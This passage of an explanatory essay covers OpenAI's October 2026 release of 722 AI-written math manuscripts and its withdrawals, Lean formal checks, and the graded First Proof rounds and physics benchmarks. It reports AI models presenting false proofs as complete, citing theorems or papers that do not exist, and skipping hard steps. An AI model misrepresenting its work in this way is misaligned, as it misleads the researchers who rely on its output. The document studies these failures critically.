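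Fournier-Facio blamed OpenAI's publicity rather than its mathematicians, who he thought had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the manuscript. OpenAI has since removed the claim about a decade without progress. On its current page, the company accepts responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and formal proofs, and argues that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading.

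That argument doesn't answer Miller, who wanted a citation to the paper in which the idea first appeared, not authorship of Astra's proof. The mistake resembles the one about the Erdős problems ten months earlier. OpenAI again made a false claim about the state of the literature, though this time it accompanied proofs that were correct and new.

### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. An unreleased model produced them, and OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

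*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the release as possibly the biggest single day in the history of mathematics and puts the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems, according to a list drawn up by AI systems. Only 78 of the 372 main results are counterexamples, which refute a general claim with one case. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.

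One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. Earlier work had excluded only a thin region that narrows farther up the strip. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

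### What the figure of 4,000 adds

Readers can calculate a success rate if they know the number of attempts. The model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues call the overall result "insanely impressive" but note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. Both rates could be right if the earlier problems were easier, because a success rate depends strongly on which problems are tried.

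Readers could not have made this calculation from the August announcement. A 6% success rate on problems that specialists had failed to solve is extraordinary, but mathematicians can also infer from it that a typical attempt on a similar problem will probably fail.

This figure doesn't measure how often the model's claimed proofs were false. When the model failed to solve a problem, it may have reported that it had no proof, or it may have written a convincing false one. The difference matters to anyone who uses the model without OpenAI's help. If the model claimed to have solved 400 problems and somebody removed 28 false proofs before publication, 7% of its claims were false. If it claimed to have solved 2,000 and the same 372 proofs were correct, 81% were false. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of problems the model claimed to have solved.

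It also matters that OpenAI supplied the October problems itself. In February, it had run a model on all ten problems of First Proof, which were set by outside mathematicians. The October announcement mentions statistics on how many problems the model attempted, but not a list of the ones it failed. Such a list would let specialists judge how hard the 4,000 problems were and which subjects the model handles badly.

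Outsiders can check a proof without the model that produced it, which is an advantage over most scientific output. But they cannot rerun the model on the same problem to see whether it succeeds every time, change the prompt, or try a problem of their own. Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten results. The same ten come with summaries of the model's reasoning, which may leave out false starts. Most results came from one prompt, but OpenAI says that the zeta result, the most famous, did not come from its standard procedure. The average of three hours is therefore a poor guide to the effort behind it.

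The release comes closer to counting every result than to meeting any other condition for a fair test. It does least to show how the system would perform in the configuration users will have, because nobody outside OpenAI could use the model.

### Three withdrawals and fourteen revisions

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, the day after posting them. At least one was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to the company's change log, all three withdrawals resulted from a single wrong sign, which made a count that had to be zero come out non-zero. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

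One wrong sign can invalidate the rest of a calculation. Suppose a count is the sum of two contributions, 3 and −3, so the total is 0. If the author writes the second as +3, the total becomes 6, and every later step that uses the 6 is worthless. Those steps may still be logical, so a reader who starts after the mistake will find nothing wrong. The invalid step looks valid, and it is especially hard to see because the error is a single character.

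The release also includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new papers from the same collection, so anyone checking it by hand must check those too. This dependence is a risk of publishing hundreds of connected results at once.

By 10 October, 14 other manuscripts had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at the frontier of mathematics, where authors often fix gaps after others read a first version. A repair is much less serious than a withdrawal, because the main result still holds.

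The three withdrawals are a minimum count of the manuscripts that are wrong. They cover only the fatal errors that somebody had found and OpenAI had acknowledged within a day, and nobody could have read all 722 research manuscripts in that time. Dividing 3 by 722 gives 0.4%, but that would be the rate of fatal errors found only if specialists had carefully read every manuscript. If they had read 20 and found these three, the rate among those they read would be 15%.

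The three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they are not three independent failures. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The errors that matter most are therefore likely to be in the part of the collection without formal proofs, which should have its own error rate.

A random sample would give a better estimate of how often fatal errors occur than examples the developer chose. If specialists read 60 randomly chosen manuscripts without formal proofs and found no fatal errors, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of such manuscripts contain one.

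OpenAI warned readers in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", a statement quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science and related papers. This warning is more useful than the one under every Galactica output, because readers can see which results have formal proofs and be more suspicious of the rest.

### Two figures for the share with formal proofs

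Reports differ on how much of the collection has Lean code, mainly because they count different things. OpenAI said it had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts (42%), according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The Xena post gives about 45% of the original 722 papers, roughly 325, but that figure includes every paper that came with any Lean code. For some of these, the code proves only an intermediate result.

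| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 300 of 719 manuscripts (42%) | Main result formalized |
| About 45% of 722 papers | Some Lean code, possibly for a lesser result |
| About 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code | Code does not state the paper's main theorem |

The last row comes from the Xena post and counts theorems rather than manuscripts, so the 38 can't be subtracted directly from the 300. OpenAI never claimed that every piece of code covered a main theorem. The post's author suspects that some formalizations were unfinished at release and that OpenAI published what it had.

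One example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The paper claims a proof with no restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code matches Corollary 5.4, which the author calls an impressive achievement in its own right. That corollary is proved, but the full conjecture still depends on the written argument.

### What a Lean check settles

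A successful Lean check proves the theorem as written in code, however long the argument is. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error like the one in the withdrawn papers. Readers don't need to trust the model or OpenAI to rely on the check, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

As an example of a mismatch, the Xena post gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's usual symbol for the natural numbers includes zero. A statement that uses it without excluding zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will pass the checker.

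A mistake that makes a statement false is harmless, since the proof will fail. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove than the paper's theorem, for instance by adding a condition that the paper doesn't mention.

Comparing the two statements is much harder for some results than for others. The formal statement of the zeta result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging it. The comparison is far harder for the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

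The best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that it has a proof. If the code had defined one of the groups incorrectly, the classification would probably have been false, and so impossible to prove. This reasoning works well for a theorem that gives an exact and complete list, but less well for one that a small mistake could make trivial.

Somebody also has to run the check, which can be difficult for the largest projects. Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena post to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. Whoever runs the check should also confirm that the code adds no axioms of its own, because Lean accepts axioms without proof.

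The Xena post disagrees both with people who think any paper with Lean code must be correct and with sceptics who dismiss formal proofs altogether because Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability and AI systems look for ways to cheat. Its author wrote in November that people had not yet systematically tested all of OpenAI's code, but that he had no reason to expect any of it to fail. He counted 38 papers whose code does not prove the main theorem but does prove a lesser result.

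Claims outside the code need the same checking as any other text from a language model. Examples include a statement in the introduction that a problem has been open for decades, or a remark that extends the theorem to a new case.

Lean also cannot determine who deserves credit for a proof. It would accept the sphere-packing argument whether the idea came from Miller in 2016 or from Astra ten years later. A dispute over credit arose again in September, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians overshadowed the result. Axios sees a wider issue of trust, because researchers may hesitate to discuss unpublished ideas with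 a laboratory's tools if they fear losing credit. Settling such a dispute would require knowing what the model had seen, which a proof does not show.

### Objections to the October release

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release the next day in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It said mathematicians had not asked for this work, denied that the release advanced mathematics, and called the posting of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding.

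Part of the dispute concerns an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI helped assemble the group and said it followed the group's recommendations on publishing results. But the group had also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI refused, saying it had to keep evaluating its internal models to develop better tools for mathematics and other sciences.

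OpenAI had therefore followed the advice on how to publish but not the advice on whether to do the work, so the association is right that it ignored a central request. The association's broader claim, that the release does not advance mathematics, is hard to accept if mathematics includes knowing which statements are true, since hundreds of the results have formal proofs. The claim makes more sense if progress means improving people's understanding, because a long proof that nobody has read does not do that. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had raised a similar concern in an open letter, warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research.

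Other mathematicians worried about the work of checking and absorbing so much at once. In a report by The Verge, which Signal Desk summarizes, more than three dozen of them reacted to the release with words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". The checking now falls largely on people outside OpenAI. Formal proofs reduce this work for the results they cover, but specialists still have to read the other manuscripts line by line, look for missing citations and identify which ideas are new. Generating an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a specialist could easily need weeks to check a long one.

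OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs as it obtains them, to improve the citations and explanations in future releases, and to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. It also says it is working towards a responsible release of the model. Releasing the model would address the complaint that outsiders cannot examine it, and would let mathematicians count how often it offers a false proof in output that OpenAI has not selected. It would not satisfy the Association for Human Mathematics, which would object even if all the manuscripts were correct.

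## Tests graded by specialists

OpenAI did not say in its October announcement how many false proofs the model had produced along the way. Mathematicians can count false proofs themselves if they choose the problems, keep the answers secret and grade everything a model returns. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians started in February 2026, has come closer to meeting these conditions with each of its three rounds.

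### Round one: ten secret answers

On 5 February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. Most came from lemmas, minor theorems that serve as steps towards a larger result. In *First Proof* (2026), they explain that they wanted questions mathematicians really work on, with answers no model could look up. Each question had a human proof of about five pages that had never appeared online. The team first posted the proofs in encrypted form, so that nobody could read them early and the team could not change them, and then released them on 13 February.

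In the meantime, anyone could try the questions on any system. The team set no grading scheme because it wanted to learn how to design a proper benchmark.

The team also tested two of the best public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and got correct proofs for only the ninth and tenth questions. Some answers to Andrew Blumberg's question cited lemmas that did not exist, and one attributed the result to an invented paper. Martin Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as a detailed proof. For Daniel Spielman's question, Gemini produced a purported proof that was vague about how to finish the argument. ChatGPT responded that it could not answer the question and gave a correct but weaker result.

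Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University asked about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. One model's proof smoothed the surface near each corner and along each edge. It wrongly assumed that these regions could be kept apart, when every edge runs into a corner. Abouzaid knew that something was missing because the proof never explained how the pieces fitted together, but he found the false step only after reading it carefully.

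The models also succeeded on a question from Tammy Kolda, which asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI answer needed less computation than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper that the model had not cited.

### OpenAI's count of its own proofs

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions on 14 February, from an internal model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the count to at least five. OpenAI's own specialists had included the proof for the second question among the six, but the official commentary and other mathematicians had since persuaded the company that it was wrong.

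OpenAI said its staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed drafts between it and ChatGPT. For some questions, they chose the best of several attempts. The essay *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this human input strictly against the project's rules. The organisers wanted to test models working alone but enforced no rules in this round. The five proofs show what OpenAI's model and staff could do together in about a week.

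Most submissions from all sources were "very convincing nonsense", in Scientific American's words. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not on the team, estimated that the models had together solved perhaps eight of the ten questions. He told Scientific American that they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would overstate a published result when citing it, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. He added that students also make errors, but unintentionally, whereas "the models are not very honest".

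Abouzaid said the round had taught the team how difficult it can be to check such proofs. He thought some of the mistakes were ones no human who understood the vocabulary would make. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

### Round two: controlled runs and referees

For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves, on their own cloud account. They accepted only systems that used publicly available models, and turned down offers to test a company's most advanced internal model. Nature called this round the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

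Mathematicians from many fields supplied new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. A specialist checked each human proof before the test. The contributors tried the problems on several public models, using a service that kept no data. The team dropped two problems because a model had found all or most of the answer in the literature. These models solved none of the ten problems finally chosen, so the set was probably somewhat harder for AI than a random sample of research questions.

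Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without further human input. The four systems returned 39 solutions. Thirty referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade them, with two or three reading each solution. The referees saw a randomly assigned animal name for each system, such as Ocelot or Badger, instead of its real name.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a grading scale borrowed from mathematics journals: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A solution in either of the top two grades passed. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the editors told them to imagine a competent mathematician in the field fixing it, and to ask themselves whether they would trust the correction without seeing it. This standard is what news reports meant by "basically right".

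| System | Solutions that passed | Cost of the run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing for the sixth problem because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed otherwise. Technical faults also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Momus's score is weak evidence about that model.

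ProofCouncil and the UCLA system are harnesses, programs that call a model many times to draft, check and improve its work. Both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, though ProofCouncil could also call Claude and Gemini. ProofCouncil produced the best solution of the round, to a problem about an equation driven by random noise. The solution took a new approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

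The fourth problem, in metric geometry, shows why the referees' comments are worth reading along with the scores. Both solutions count as failures, but only ChatGPT's could have misled a reader. ProofCouncil's solution cost $951, made some real progress and was clearly labelled as falling short of a proof. ChatGPT's cost $10 and was presented as a full proof. It quoted a theorem almost identical to the problem and deduced the answer in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

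In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid says he worries about grant proposals with large budgets for tokens. He sees this as a question of research funding and productivity.

### What the referees found

The solutions often handled routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one. On a problem about matroids, which generalize the idea of independence in geometry, ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly, but at the crucial point it wrote only one vague paragraph, appealing to standard arguments and citing several important works that did not support the claim.

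An error can also depend on a single word. ChatGPT's solution to the problem about random noise required a property to hold at every starting point, but it cited a result that guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. This was the key point, according to the submission. The editors wrote that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

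Momus was supposed to prove that certain algebras have a property called proper proximality, but it made up an incorrect definition of the property and cited a paper written before anyone had defined it for algebras of this kind. The rest of the solution therefore had nothing to do with the problem.

The referees also found many missing citations. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, had adapted the second problem from his article on the shortest possible paper Möbius band. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of the article line by line and reused its labels, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human submission for this.

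The solution still passed. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, had described a stricter plan that required proofs to cite everything properly. But the editors told referees that a correct and comprehensible proof should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. A pass in this round therefore means that the mathematics was right or easy to fix, not that a journal would have published the paper.

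### Round three

The organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October on ten new problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees this time scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system that declined a problem got 0, so a wrong proof could score lower than no answer. This follows the principle Kalai and colleagues had recommended for benchmarks.

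| System | Main model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

Each of the ten problems was solved correctly by at least one system. Siege got three of the five problems it attempted right, while GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten. Siege's answers were therefore no more reliable than Astra's, even though it declined half the problems, but five answers are too few to be sure.

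Humanize used an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. It cost about $2,000 in total, and every solution it submitted had major errors. Referees found it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof (2026) concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where they had trailed by roughly four months.

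### How far models have moved since May

OpenAI's entry rose from five correct solutions to seven between the two rounds, while its cost fell from $117 to $36. ProofCouncil rose from six to nine and cost about 40% less. First Proof describes ProofCouncil's gain as two problems rather than three, apparently because it counts a first-round solution that was lost to technical errors.

The problems differed between rounds, though, and ten is a small sample. If a system had the same 60% chance of solving any problem in both rounds, it would still solve at least two more problems in the second round about a quarter of the time. The drop in cost is more certain than the rise in accuracy. The evidence for progress is stronger if we consider both entries and the longer proofs allowed in October, but GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil could also search the web in that round.

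Running a newer system on the old problems avoids the first difficulty. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in September with Ansatz, a new harness from the university whose earlier system had passed five of those problems. Ansatz used GPT-5.6 Sol without web access and recorded nine complete solutions and one partial one. It used more than 900 million tokens, and the simplest system in the same comparison passed only four problems, so the harness and the extra computing probably account for much of the result.

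However, language models, not referees, judged these solutions. In a related experiment, the agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them, and they rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A separate model then examined 206 of the accepted ones and rejected 20. The researchers did not choose the 206 entirely at random, so the share rejected can't serve as an error rate, but self-review was clearly too lenient. After the second check, one of the seven problems that the self-reviewing agents had apparently solved no longer counted as solved.

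### Assistants that read and cite the literature

First Proof tests whether models can prove mathematical statements, but Meta built Galactica mainly to find, summarize and connect papers. Specialists have also graded newer assistants on those tasks.

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, searches about 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer from the passages it finds, then criticizes and revises the draft. In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), 16 scientists compared the system's answers with 108 written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts' 51% of the time when it used a small model trained for the task, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answers of GPT-4o without the search system 32% of the time.

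Retrieval improved references even more. GPT-4o on its own invented 78% to 90% of its citations, whereas OpenScholar cited about as accurately as the human experts. This is good evidence that a system with a searchable library can avoid the fabricated references Galactica was known for.

The preference scores are harder to interpret because OpenScholar's answers were at least roughly twice as long as the experts', and graders liked their wider coverage. A longer answer can mention more relevant papers and still contain more false statements. A preference of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were accurate, or that the experts made more mistakes.

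The company Edison Scientific introduced Kosmos in November 2025. The system takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In a typical run, it reads about 1,500 papers, runs about 42,000 lines of code and writes a report that links each statement to code or a paper. For the paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from three of its reports.

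| Kind of statement | Accurate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos was least accurate in its interpretations, which are also the hardest part of its output for a reader to check. A reader can rerun an analysis or open a cited paper, but an interpretation combines several results, and no single source can confirm it. For example, a report might correctly state that a protein is more common in diseased tissue, correctly cite a paper on what the protein does, and then wrongly conclude that the protein causes the disease.

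The overall figure of 79.4% could mislead a reader who cares mainly about the conclusions. It also depends on how many statements of each kind the auditors picked. If they had picked equal numbers of all three, the average would have been about 75%. The figure for synthesis comes from only 19 statements, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

*Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya et al., 2026) tested six systems as literature assistants in high-temperature superconductivity. Specialists in the field wrote 67 questions, assembled 1,726 papers, and graded the systems' answers on balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. Balance matters here because physicists still disagree about why these materials superconduct, so an assistant that confidently presents one theory could mislead a newcomer without citing anything false.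 The two systems that answered from the selected papers beat the general chatbots, especially on completeness and evidence, but all six had serious weaknesses.

The models in that study were of GPT-4o's generation, so First Proof's attribution scores are better evidence about current models. In June, referees found a missing or wrong reference in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. In October, they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Models have improved at attribution, but more of GPT-6 Astra's solutions had correct proofs than had adequate citations.

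### What access to papers adds in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, with and without web search, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. An agent here is a model with software that lets it use tools, such as a programming language. Specialists contributed the problems. Many adapted a calculation from one of their own papers, changing some of its conditions so that the published answer no longer applied. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in a day or less.

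| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Search made little difference, although many problems needed detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of that literature. The Galactica team had hoped to achieve something similar by storing scientific knowledge in a model's parameters.

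A real and relevant paper could also lead a model to make mistakes when its details didn't match the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper for one problem and used the initial data given there instead of the data in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web access. Gemini and GLM copied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime into a problem with four dimensions.

### When the graders are wrong

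Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, which gave it a lower score. When they looked closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the corrections, Astra was right in all of these cases.

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of strong models most. Suppose four of the 50 reference answers are wrong. A model that solves every problem correctly scores 46 out of 50, or 92%, and all four of its recorded errors are mistakes in the key. A model that solves half the problems loses only about two points. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded errors may therefore be mistakes in the key.

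Test questions can also be flawed. An automated review after the final runs found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so different answers could be correct. The team changed the answer key to accept the versions it had seen. The only problem Astra missed, which no agent solved, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The expected solution relied on what Chandra and colleagues call some play on the terms in the prompt.

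Graders who recheck only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it. The risk of an inflated score is small in *TheoPhysEval* because a program compares long numerical answers, and a wrong answer is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident. The risk is greater for proofs, because a referee can miss a false step and there may be no second check.

First Proof reduced both risks by having a specialist check each human proof in advance and by giving each AI solution to at least two referees. Jiang and colleagues reproduce the referees' recommendations for the second round. The referees disagreed about whether a solution should pass in only one of 39 cases, so the results probably didn't depend on unusually strict or lenient individuals. But the referees could discuss mathematical questions with one another during the meeting, and they could all have missed the same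 error.

### What graded tests gain and lose

Most of these tests report both how many answers the graders examined and how many were wrong, so neither a company nor its critics can select only the best or worst attempts. Most posts about Galactica did not report both numbers, and neither did OpenAI's October announcement. First Proof also published the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs for its second and third rounds, so other mathematicians can dispute particular verdicts.

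The samples are small, however. Nine correct solutions out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100%. Astra's 49 out of 50 in physics gives a much narrower range, from about 89% to almost 100%. But Chandra and colleagues could use 50 problems because a program checked the final answers, and such a program can't check the reasoning. They also ran each agent only once on each version of the test, so the scores don't show how often an agent would repeat a correct answer.

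People's time is the largest resource these tests use. In First Proof's second round, 30 specialists spent two days grading 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of work per solution. Others had already written and checked the problems. Running ChatGPT on all ten problems cost $117. Scientific American quotes Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, describing grading AI solutions as "kind of a painful, thankless task".

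Open-ended research also costs more to test than calculation. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of about $2.30 per problem in *TheoPhysEval* with web search, but $26.91 per run in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which gives agents whole research tasks in physics. The average run took an hour and 45 minutes, and the most expensive 5% cost more than $90 each. Specialists also have more to read when they grade a long task than when they check a single number.

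The results go out of date quickly. First Proof graded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and its successor in October. By late November, *Humanity's First Exam* was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than anything in First Proof's third round. The fourth round is due in January 2027. The best expert comparisons of literature assistants are even more out of date, since they involve models from 2024 and 2025. An organisation can reuse its questions to measure progress only if it keeps them secret, and First Proof publishes its questions so that others can check its work.

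We also learn little about ordinary users from these tests. Specialists wrote the questions, checked that they made sense and knew that each had an answer. A researcher working outside their field may ask an ambiguous question or one with a false premise. Chandra and colleagues point out that choosing a worthwhile problem and turning it into a calculation come first in physics, and that current agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. But users can ask follow-up questions, and the team believes such feedback would substantially improve even the weakest agents.

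Feedback helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. In First Proof, specialists had two days, colleagues to consult and good reason to expect errors. A doctoral student who asks ChatGPT for a proof has none of these advantages and might easily miss the difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere".
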